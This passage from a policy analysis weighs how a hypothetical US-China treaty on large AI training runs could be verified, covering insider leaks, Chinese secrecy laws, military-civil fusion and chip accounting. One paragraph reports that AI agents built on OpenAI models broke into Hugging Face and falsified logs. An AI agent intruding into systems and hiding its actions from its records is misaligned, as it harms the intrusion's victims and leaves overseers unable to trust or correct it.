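The chance of a leak depends almost entirely on the product of *n* and *q*, so a thousand people are about as likely to produce one as a hundred people who are each ten times more likely to leak. For the chance to reach the 80 per cent assigned earlier to State A, each of the thousand would need a yearly leak probability of 0.16 per cent. For it to reach 30 per cent, at which both states had a reason to cheat, each would need a probability of only 0.036 per cent. No opinion poll could distinguish between those two rates.

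The longer a secret programme lasts, the more likely an insider is to expose it. Even if each of a thousand insiders had only a 0.01 per cent chance a year of doing so, the chance of exposure over ten years would be 63 per cent. This favours societal verification where a state has to keep a stockpile or a factory hidden indefinitely. A single training run is over in months, though the preparations for it and the finished model would give insiders more time to expose it.

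The number of insiders who would know of a violation is also easy to overestimate. Melman noted that many American industrial workers did not know what their products were for, sometimes because managers deliberately kept it from them. The problem is worse under a treaty that allows large training runs if states declare them. An engineer could spend months on an undeclared run, see nothing unusual, and assume that the company's lawyers had sent in the notice. Perhaps only a few executives and officials would know of the violation. If the parties published their declarations, any engineer could check whether her project was listed, and there would be many more potential witnesses. That number would shrink again as companies handed more of the engineering to AI agents.

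The assumption that insiders act independently is the most doubtful part of this estimate. People on a secret project have usually passed the same vetting and heard the same justification, and they watch one another and fear the same punishment. If nobody would ever talk in nine programmes out of ten, while each insider in the tenth had a 1 per cent chance of talking every year, the average chance per insider would still be 0.1 per cent a year. But the tenth programme would be almost certain to leak and the others never would, so the overall chance of exposure would be about 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

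An accident or a change of government, for example, can shift loyalties in the other direction, and several people may then come forward at once. Their agreement makes the story more credible, but it does not make up for the programmes in which nobody spoke.

### Secrets that democracies kept and closed states lost

Democracies have kept secrets before, which supports this caution. Feld cited the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, as an example of a government spending enormous sums in relative secrecy. That was wartime, when the press and the staff had strong reasons to co-operate. Weimar Germany is stronger evidence, because it was a democracy at peace and still evaded the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles. Koch and colleagues explain that its political leaders either sympathised with the army's evasions or were too weak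 to resist them, given the army's popularity.

Dewey's argument that open politics forces a government to comply depends on the public wanting compliance. If Americans came to believe that China was already cheating on an AI treaty, many engineers might regard a secret American training run as a sensible precaution, and some editors might decide not to publish what they knew about it.

Closed states have also lost important secrets. In 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wanted to bring down the Islamic Republic, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. The International Atomic Energy Agency then inspected and found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to Wasil and colleagues. Iraq became more open about its nuclear programme after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected. A review from the peace group Science for Peace cites Iraqi defectors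 as evidence that citizen reporting can work even under a totalitarian government. But an exile group has a motive to exaggerate, and the Iranian disclosure led to action because inspectors could check it. If a treaty gave inspectors no right to do so, the accused government could simply deny the story.

Degrees of openness also matter. Koch and colleagues judge that Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost*, or greater openness, made it harder for Moscow to keep breaking arms control treaties in secret, and that violations declined after the Soviet Union fell and independent media could examine the new government. China today publishes much more about its technology than the Soviet Union did. Its AI companies release technical papers and some downloadable models, so outsiders can test those models and ask whether the declared training runs could have produced them. But the companies choose what to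 release, and outsiders would not get to test a model from a covert programme.

Rotblat's method of watching for scientists who stop publishing would be less useful for AI in either country. American laboratories keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so an engineer may stop publishing just because they changed employers. Feld pointed out that any register of specialists would also miss people who went straight from university into a secret laboratory.

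Newer technology helps with some of this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has argued that smartphones and social networks make informal inspection by ordinary people increasingly practical. Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, describes a surge in groups outside government that supply intelligence on nuclear activities, which has created the impression that more transparency would almost surely bring security. A passer-by with a phone can show that a building exists and that lorries are arriving, but only people who work there can show what the chips are running.

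After agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing could read in the international press how many agents had taken part and that they had falsified logs. Officials in Washington would struggle to learn as much about a similar episode in China if the company and the government both wanted to keep it quiet. An undeclared training run would be harder to expose than the break-in, because no outside victim would have reason to notice it and raise the alarm. Falsified logs would add to the difficulty, since employees cannot report what their own records conceal from them.

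A free press also publishes allegations that turn out to be wrong. Suppose that a real violation in State A would produce a public allegation with probability 0.8, and that in an honest year a false one would appear with probability 0.3. If State B's government began with a 20 per cent suspicion, an allegation would raise it only to

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4.

State A would still probably be innocent, but State B would have a reasonable case for sending inspectors. A false rumour about a site in State B might never reach anyone who could ask for a visit.

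## Why state-directed economies are hard to declare

A training run can be called undeclared only if there is a declaration to check it against. In the reference case, each government declares its runs above the threshold, so it has to know where its country's large clusters are, who controls them and what they are used for. If the treaty treats military computing differently, the government also has to decide which runs are military.

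In an invented example, a city's investment company owns a data centre that holds 38,000 chips, the average for a site in State B. A private cloud company runs the building, owns half the chips, and rents out capacity to a carmaker, a university and an institute that belongs to a state-owned arms manufacturer. If the university trains a model there that crosses the threshold, the duty to report could fall on the city, the cloud company or the university. Each may assume that another has reported the run, which then goes undeclared although nobody meant to hide it. If all three report it, the state will have declared three runs, and inspectors will find evidence of only one.

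China's government works through state firms, private firms and local authorities, and its declarations could go wrong in three ways. Beijing may know about a run and choose not to declare it. It may want a full declaration but not know about the run, because a company or a local official has hidden it. Or everyone may know about the run and disagree over whether the treaty covers it, because the same firms and chips serve civilian and military customers.

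| Why the declaration is wrong | Who knows about the run | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing conceals the run | The leadership and the people on the project | Evidence that Beijing does not control |
| Beijing doesn't know about the run | The company, perhaps local officials | Audits by the central government |
| Civilian and military work overlap | Possibly everyone involved | Clearer definitions in the treaty |

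A foreign government that finds an undeclared cluster may be unable to tell whether the country's leadership hid it or a company did. Suppose, with invented figures, that State A puts the chance that State B's leadership is hiding a cluster at 5 per cent and the chance that a company is hiding one at 15 per cent. If State A is equally likely to find either kind, there is a one in four chance that a cluster it finds was hidden by the leadership. But a government caught cheating would want to blame somebody lower down, and Shevardnadze made an excuse of this sort about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The government's next actions are better evidence than its explanation, especially whether it stops the work and lets inspectors in.

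### Secrecy and intelligence laws

If Beijing made a false declaration, Chinese secrecy law would discourage anyone else in China from correcting it. The law would not prevent Beijing from making a full declaration, since a government that signs a treaty can release its own secrets.

China's legislature revised the Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024. Article 2, reproduced in Chinese in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines state secrets as matters that bear on national security and interests, that officials have designated through a legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a certain time. Article 28 restricts how people may hold, pass on or disclose secret material. The lawyer Ross (2024) points out in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revised definition still covers a broad range of topics. The number of chips in a commercial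 data centre is not an obvious state secret, but officials could designate it as one, and an engineer who then sent the number to foreign inspectors would be breaking the law.

Article 64 concerns "work secrets", which are sensitive official matters that fall short of state secrets. Ross considered the term vague. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* gives a less alarming interpretation, that the rules on work secrets mainly bind government agencies and related bodies, as the Civil Servant Law has done since 2005. If that is right, Article 64 poses little risk to a private cloud company. It poses more risk to the official who keeps the city's list of data centres, which inspectors would want to compare with the national list.

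China also regulates what information may leave the country. The American counter-intelligence agency NCSC (2023) warned companies that Beijing regards the uncontrolled outflow of information as a security risk, and that a revised counter-espionage law had expanded beyond state secrets and intelligence and could now cover almost any document or data related to national security. Before sending its computing logs to an international inspectorate, a company would want a written exemption from that law, even if its government had signed the treaty.

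Other laws oblige companies to help the state. Under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, all organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence agencies", according to the English version that a Canadian MP read out and openparliament.ca reproduces. Another clause lets an intelligence department demand "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any relevant organisation or citizen, according to a translation by China Justice Observer, a legal information site. Article 11 of the National Security Law of 2015 gives companies "duties and obligations to safeguard national security". China Justice Observer's list of duties under that law includes providing facilities for security work, which could presumably include space in a data centre, and keeping any state secrets learned in the process. Article 9 of the National Defense Law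 of 1997 makes anyone who refuses to perform national defence obligations legally liable.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations in China's intelligence law "ill-defined and open-ended". Mike Pence, as vice-president, and Mike Pompeo, as secretary of state, went further, saying that Chinese law forced companies to share their technology with the military. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai dispute this in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found no statute requiring such sharing. China's legislature had considered a dedicated law since 2012 but had made little progress on a draft by 2020, and the general security laws were too vague to support a working system of forced transfers.

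Kania and Laskai reasonably doubt that coercion could integrate a whole economy with its army, but they also write that the party-state needs no law to make a particular company hand something over. In a democracy, the company could go to court or to the newspapers. A covert training run would need the co-operation of only one or two companies, and Kania and Laskai think Beijing can apply that sort of selective pressure.

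### What Beijing may not know

China's central government has had trouble getting honest reports from its own officials. Under the air pollution plan for 2013 to 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect local factories. Local leaders earned credit for economic growth, so cutting pollution could hurt them more than lying about it. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

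The central teams show that Beijing can check on its provinces when it wants to, but it was slow to do so even though residents could see the smog. Residents would not notice an undeclared training run in the same way, so the central government would have to look for one without complaints to prompt it. It would also need inspectors who could interpret a computing cluster's records, and local governments would be competing to hire the same people.

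Local officials wanted to hide pollution, but they are usually proud of a new computing hub. Guizhou, a poor inland province, has courted cloud companies, and Anhui has backed the speech-recognition company iFlytek. A provincial government is therefore unlikely to hide a large data centre, but it might accept a favoured company's account of what the chips are doing, or warn the company before auditors arrive.

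Pride can also make the numbers too high. According to CNAS, more than 35 Chinese funds for military-civil projects had appeared since 2015, with expected funding of over $68.5 billion, and there was some evidence that funds claimed more money than they had raised. A local government might similarly count chips it had ordered but not received. If it declared 38,000 and inspectors found 30,000, they would have to consider whether the other 8,000 were running somewhere else. A 5 per cent error in State B's declared total of 1.9 million chips would be 95,000 chips, more than four times the 20,000 in the hypothetical covert cluster. The same percentage error in State A would be 500,000. State A's companies probably keep better accounts, since investors and auditors read them, but they would need to be about five times as accurate to leave the same number of chips unexplained.

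Companies also have their own reasons to avoid a register. In April, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional advisory commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips despite US and Chinese restrictions. Washington had loosened its export controls in late 2025, but the US commerce secretary had just told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn inferred that Beijing preferred to promote its domestic industry even if that meant shortages.

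At an assumed $30,000 each, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, more than the covert cluster needs. A company that registered smuggled chips would admit to its own government that it had broken the rules, and it might also reveal its supplier to the Americans. It would therefore have a motive to hide the chips even if it never intended to train a model above the threshold. Beijing could offer an amnesty, but companies would have to believe it would last. Lohn's testimony covers how chips reach China but not who ends up running them, which is the information a declaration would need most.

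Some companies have resisted even direct requests. CNAS reports that when the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi first hesitated and then supplied it on paper, which was much harder to use than a digital file. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give the central bank user data for a credit-scoring programme. These cases date from before 2021, and defiance has probably become riskier. Wang (2026) reports in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta, then blocked the deal. Fear might make companies answer faster, but not necessarily more truthfully when the truth could put an executive in prison.

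### Military-civil fusion

Where civilian and military work overlap, even a well-informed and honest government could struggle to write an accurate declaration. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, firms and infrastructure. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state firms to make civilian goods too. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy that also brings civilian technology into the armed forces. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but the policy's goals appear unchanged. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to Congress's China commission, Kania (2023) called the policy a "consequential component" of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States.

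The best evidence on who supplies the Chinese military with AI comes from the military's own contract notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. For the 338 that had won at least two, the researchers used company websites and business registrations to find out who owned them.

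State-owned defence groups and institutes with long-standing military ties held 11 of the top 15 places on the list. But 243 of the 338 repeat winners, or 72 per cent, reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned firms or the research institutions did. The state-owned firms' contracts were larger, averaging about $747,000 against $170,000 for these companies. Some universities without well-documented military ties also won contracts for products with clear military uses.

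iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, shows how little a company's registration can reveal. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when the parent reportedly sold its shares. The new owners turned out to be iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues classified iFlytek Digital as a private company without state ties because that is how it describes itself, even though iFlytek has links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Under a treaty, either company could truthfully say that it did not own the other's chips. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group presents the opposite difficulty, since it has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. It might truthfully declare its own clusters and leave out those of a subsidiary that nobody had asked about.

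McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that they could see only public notices, a small fraction of the military's procurement documents, and had to rely on what companies disclosed about themselves. The sums are also too small to reveal anything about large training clusters. The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. At $30,000 a chip, an average contract would buy eight chips, and all of them together would buy fewer than 18,000. Most of the money went on other things, such as software, drones and simulators. The notices are therefore good evidence that many private firms work for the military, but not of how much computing they do for it.

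Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) used procurement records and found no significant fall in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked organisations acquired after the United States tightened its export controls in 2022. Datenna sells such research, and a count based on published tenders would miss any secret purchases. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found it seeking AI for decision support, sensors and combining data. Much of that work would involve using finished models or training modest ones, which a treaty on very large training runs would not cover.

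Kania and Laskai described fusion in 2021 as "primarily aspirational". They cited Chinese experts' estimates that only 2 per cent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Licensing was slow, state firms guarded their monopolies, and companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences. These estimates are compatible with the later procurement study, because a tiny share of China's private companies could still make up most of the military's AI suppliers.

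A declaration depends on how many chips these companies hold, and neither figure helps much in estimating that. If only 20 of a country's 1,000 technology companies, or 2 per cent, work for the military, but three of those 20 are cloud providers with 60 per cent of the country's chips, then military suppliers hold most of its computing power. CNAS reported that Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres meant to promote military-civil fusion, and that Baidu had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group that reportedly worked on command and control. But the licensing rules of the time would have barred a company like Alibaba from the most sensitive contracts because it had foreign investors.

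The overlap would matter less if the treaty covered every large run whatever its purpose, because military runs would then be listed like any others. But the armed forces probably would not agree to that, so the parties would have to decide how much to exempt. Suppose that military customers use 5 per cent of the chips at every site in State B. If the treaty closes any building with a military customer, inspectors lose access to all 1.9 million chips. If it closes only the military portion, they lose access to 1,900 chips at each of the 50 sites. One site's 1,900 chips would take more than four years to reach the illustrative threshold, but all 95,000 working together with no loss of efficiency could reach it in about a month. Real sites would lose some efficiency and take longer, but an exemption that seems harmless at one data centre could still be large enough across the country to defeat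 the treaty.

### What a powerful government could do about it

A state that directs its economy can also order companies to register their chips. According to Wang, once Beijing considers a technology strategically important, it uses regulations, subsidies, procurement and state-backed finance to push local governments, companies, banks and research institutions in the same direction. It can quickly restrict an AI product that it considers harmful. It could presumably tell every data centre operator to report its chips by a certain date and refuse finance to those that did not. To do the same, an American administration would probably have to persuade Congress to pass a law and then defend it in court.

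Registration would also make a discovered cluster more likely to be the leadership's. In the earlier example, State A thought that companies were three times as likely as State B's leadership to be hiding a cluster. If a strict register cut the chance of a company hiding one from 15 per cent to 3 per cent, and left the leadership's at 5 per cent, a discovered cluster would be the leadership's five times out of eight. A government that can find out almost anything about its companies also cannot plausibly claim that it did not know about a cluster. Foreign governments therefore have a reason to press for a national register, and Beijing may have a reason not to want a very good one.

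Beijing would still compile the register itself, and a government that can compel a complete register can also compel a false one. State B's inspectors answer to the leadership whose honesty is in question, so their reports can help catch dishonest companies and local officials but offer little protection against a covert state programme. Foreign governments would need some evidence from outside the system, such as an independent count of chips.

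China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent, because Beijing accepts foreign inspectors there even though the sector is sensitive. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Both Chinese bodies sit within ministries under Communist Party control, so neither is as independent as a Western regulator might be. The arrangement relies on technical competence and outside checks, which might suit an AI treaty better than requiring China to create an independent regulator.

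The nuclear inspections are an easier case, however. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state and lets it keep its weapons, so the agency checks civilian facilities that China has offered for inspection and doesn't try to establish that China has no undeclared facilities elsewhere. An AI agreement on the same pattern would let inspectors confirm what happened at listed data centres but give them no say over which ones were listed. Civilian and military work are also easier to separate at a nuclear plant. A cloud company can rent the same chips to a carmaker one week and a weapons institute the next, whereas a power reactor doesn't gain military customers that quickly.

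American cloud companies have military customers too. Amazon and Microsoft competed for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, and Google pursued other Pentagon work after withdrawing from Project Maven, a controversial military AI project. According to CNAS, Chinese experts regard the United States as the country with the highest level of military-civil fusion, and Beijing has copied some American methods, including the prize competitions run by the Pentagon's research agency. American companies are freer than Chinese ones to refuse military work, but once one accepts a classified contract, a Chinese inspector has no more access to the computing involved than an American inspector has to a PLA laboratory.

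Washington would therefore probably want a military exemption of its own. An exemption for 5 per cent of each country's chips would cover 95,000 chips in State B and 500,000 in State A. State A's exempt chips could in principle cross the threshold in about six days. State B might reasonably ask for a cap on the number of exempt chips instead of a percentage. State A would then have to prove that its classified computing stayed under the cap, and would face much the same difficulty.

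## Whether democratic control of the chip supply chain makes up for secrecy

A government that compiles its own register of computing clusters can leave some out, but it has much less influence over the sales records of the foreign companies that sold it the chips. An analyst who knows roughly how many chips a country has imported, manufactured and worn out can estimate how many it should have and compare that with its official declaration. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium. This method doesn't need a free press or whistleblowers in the closed state, but it does require outsiders to see most of the supply.

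### Five governments and a handful of firms

Several kinds of companies help make an AI chip. A designer lays out the circuits. A factory prints them onto silicon discs, called wafers, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light, which must be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) for the finest patterns. A packaging plant then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

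| Step | Leading firms | Home country | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Huawei designs its own chips |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands | No access; uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines |
| Fabrication and packaging of advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC makes chips with DUV machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Cannot yet make it at scale |

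Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, July 2026) describe most of these bottlenecks and think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. Because so few plants are involved, they believe a treaty could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production. A secret factory is not yet a serious worry, because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide.

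Japanese firms make other chipmaking machines and materials, so when the United States restricted equipment sales to China, it wanted Japan's help. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of American policy, describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants that still resist some of the rules. Five governments share control of the chain, and a disagreement among them would damage an embargo more than a count of chips, because State A needs only the sales records to count them.

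Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would probably refuse to sign a treaty that gave Taiwan's government a formal role. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, so its records would be among the most useful for verification.

### An account for State B

Suppose that foreign sellers' records put State B's imports at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, give or take 5 per cent. Analysts estimate that its own factories have made another 0.6 million, give or take 20 per cent, and that 0.1 million have worn out. These figures are invented, like the others for State B. It should then have

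1.5 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.0 million.

State B declares 1.9 million. The missing 100,000 would fill five covert clusters of 20,000 chips, but the estimate may simply be wrong. The error is 0.075 million on imports and 0.12 million on home production. If the two errors are independent, they will sometimes cancel out, and the combined error is

√(0.075² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.14 million,

which is larger than the gap. If these are standard errors, an honest State B would show a shortfall of 100,000 or more about one year in four. Suppose State A thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance that B was hiding 100,000 chips, and otherwise that it was hiding none. Finding this gap should raise its suspicion to only 24 per cent.

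If the two sources were swapped, so that State B had made 1.5 million chips and imported 0.6 million, it should still have 2.0 million. But the error on home production would now be 0.30 million, and the combined error would be about the same size. The same shortfall of 100,000 chips would raise State A's suspicion from 20 per cent to 21. The source of the chips therefore greatly affects how much a shortfall raises suspicion, even when the total doesn't change.

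The account is best at detecting large-scale cheating. The first version would clearly reveal a programme with 500,000 hidden chips, which is three and a half times the combined error. Analysts would need to know imports to within 0.5 per cent and home production to within 3 per cent to reduce the error to the size of one covert cluster.

State B also controls one of the entries, the number of chips that have worn out. If it claims 200,000 instead of 100,000, the expected total falls to 1.9 million and the gap disappears. Inspectors would want to see the worn-out chips, or at least watch State B destroy them.

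The size of a chip shipment also depends on the unit used to count it. Before Washington banned the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to meet American export rules, China imported almost $18 billion worth. That came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Since an H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's peak speed at low precision, this was about 1.5 million physical chips. Sellers' invoices list physical chips, so the treaty would have to set a conversion rate before anyone compared invoices with totals in H100-equivalents.

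### Chips sold to somebody else

Estimating imports to within 5 per cent would be an excellent result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. The range is 1.3 million wide, about two-thirds of State B's hypothetical stock.

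Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways, from diversions out of legitimate supply chains and from sales in China. The first estimate added up the diversions reported in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that these were roughly a quarter of the total. The second multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the likely volume of each. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. They agree fairly well, but both rest on guesses about unobserved smuggling, and two alleged schemes make up nine-tenths of the reported diversions.

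One of them shows how an account like State B's works for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment across Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows that none did. In the other scheme, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through an intermediary.

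An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), for 2024 alone, had a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips and put their share of the training compute China acquired that year at between 1 and 40 per cent. That estimate is too uncertain to support a precise account of China's chips.

Smuggling is especially damaging because the sellers' records place the chips in another country. If State B leaves 300,000 smuggled chips out of its declaration, the declaration will still match the sellers' figures for State B. Finding the chips would mean auditing buyers in places such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which might not have signed the treaty. Front companies can also deceive the manufacturer. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC this way. An analyst who assumed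 that SMIC had made those chips would overestimate the output of China's factories.

Chinese government records can help identify buyers of restricted chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 military and government procurement records to map a network of 374 companies. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached users in China. These investigations are better at finding buyers than at counting chips, and Beijing could stop publishing the records if a treaty made them valuable for verification.

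American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centres, so some of the compute they use never enters China. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* calls this perhaps the biggest loophole in the controls. But a rented cluster in an open country is easier to verify than a smuggled one in Shenzhen, because the data centre's operator has the customer's records and answers to a government other than China's. If Washington closed the loophole, more of this work might move to places it cannot monitor.

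### What China makes at home

Outsiders have to estimate Chinese chip production from figures such as the number of wafers processed and the yield, which is the share of chips that work. In an invented example, they estimate that State B's factories process 25,000 wafers a year for AI chips, with 60 chips on each wafer and a yield of 40 per cent. That makes 600,000 working chips. If the true yield were 50 per cent, the factories would have made 750,000, and the extra 150,000 would fill more than seven covert clusters. The number of wafers depends partly on lithography machines, which foreign companies sold and often still service. The yield is known mainly inside the factory and can change from month to month.

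Memory sales offer a second way to count chips. If each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and foreign makers sold State B 4.8 million stacks, it cannot have made more than 600,000 chips with them. This limit holds only until State B can make its own memory in volume, and stockpiled or smuggled stacks would raise it. The Washington think tank IFP wants the American government to bar all exports of the DUV machines that China needs for AI chips and to enforce its memory controls more tightly. That would reduce Chinese output but also leave foreign sellers with fewer records of it.

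Huawei's current production appears to be small. The policy paper *2028* (2026), from the American AI company Anthropic, cites an analysis of published product plans that puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. For every million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes in 2026, Huawei would make about 40,000, enough for two covert clusters. Huawei's output could still grow while its share falls. If Nvidia tripled its production in a year, Huawei's share would drop from 4 per cent to 2 even if its own output grew by half.

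Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and wants tighter export controls, while Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wants to sell more chips in China. Huang has said that the compute needed to train a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos is "abundantly available in China", according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. The newsletter pointed out that he also said Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better. Both claims about Chinese supply could be partly right, since a country can be far behind in total compute and still have enough for one large run, which is what matters for a treaty with a threshold.

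China is trying to move chip production home. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping at a meeting with technology executives that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. Ren had an incentive to sound confident in front of Xi, but CSIS thought such predictions should be taken seriously. The consultancy Sinolytics, in *China's AI compute centers*, cites reports that provinces including Gansu and Guizhou offer electricity discounts of up to 50 per cent to large data centres that use Chinese chips. Each subsidised centre moves State B's account a little from the first version towards the second, where the error is twice as large.

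### How small a hidden cluster could be

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to the rest. The blog's author wrote some of the group's plan, so he is not an independent judge of it.

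In State B, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 30,000 chips, enough to cross the illustrative threshold in about 97 days. In State A, it would be 150,000 chips, enough to cross it in about 19 days. The forecasters calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from what it had hidden, so 1.5 per cent might be tolerable for their purposes. But in the reference case a single undeclared run is a violation, and an error of a few per cent leaves room for several.

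Accounting for 98.5 per cent of chips looks ambitious given what outside researchers have found so far. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that used public sources to locate 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, looking only for large sites, and traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave roughly a million chips, about 5 per cent, unaccounted for. Governments that could make sellers disclose their sales records would do better, but they would have to cut the remainder to about 300,000. They would also have to detect when a chip had moved on from its first buyer, as Megaspeed's may have.

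Finding the buildings is a different problem from tracing the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can still usually detect a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place beside such a small building. A 1,000-chip facility has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with no visible sign of them on the outside.

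Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single piece of research. A program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Four misses are weak evidence of where the limit lies, and intelligence agencies may be able to see smaller sites. But the estimate assumes no deception. If a state conceals its facilities, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

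A site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to cross the illustrative threshold. The 30,000 chips that the AI Futures estimate leaves untraced in State B could be housed in three buildings at the limit of detection, or in 30 buildings that look like supermarkets from above. Training one model across 30 sites would be slower, but how much slower depends on techniques that are still improving.

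Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, the parties need to search only for chips that were hidden when the treaty began. Those chips will wear out, but better algorithms could make the hidden stock more dangerous faster than breakdowns shrink it. If a tenth of State B's 30,000 hidden chips failed each year, fewer than 20,000 would be left after four years. But if the computation needed for a given ability also halved every year, as in the earlier invented example, the remaining chips could do as much as about 315,000 could when the treaty began.

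### Supply as a threat

Supplier governments can also punish a violator by cutting off its chip supply. In the earlier example, deterring State B required a 0.75 chance of detection, because the gain from cheating was three times the loss from being caught, *L*, but inspections provided only a 0.5 chance. Suppose that losing foreign chips would raise State B's loss from *L* to 4*L*. The required chance would fall to 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43, and the existing inspections would be enough. A credible threat to cut off supply could therefore deter State B without more intrusive inspections than it would allow.

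The threat weakens as State B makes more of its own chips. Imports made up 71 per cent of the chips it had acquired in the first version of the account and 29 per cent in the second. If the extra loss shrinks in proportion, it falls from 3*L* to 1.2*L*, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 0.58. State B once more has a reason to cheat, and outsiders have also become worse at counting its chips.

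A supplier also can't threaten to cut off chips it isn't selling. The United States already bars sales of its most advanced chips to China, and China has restricted some of the chips the United States allows. Epoch AI notes that China limited imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its ban on the chip in July 2025. A promise to resume sales might still appeal to Chinese AI companies, which complain about the shortage of chips, but it would appeal less to the Chinese government, which wants those companies to buy from Huawei.

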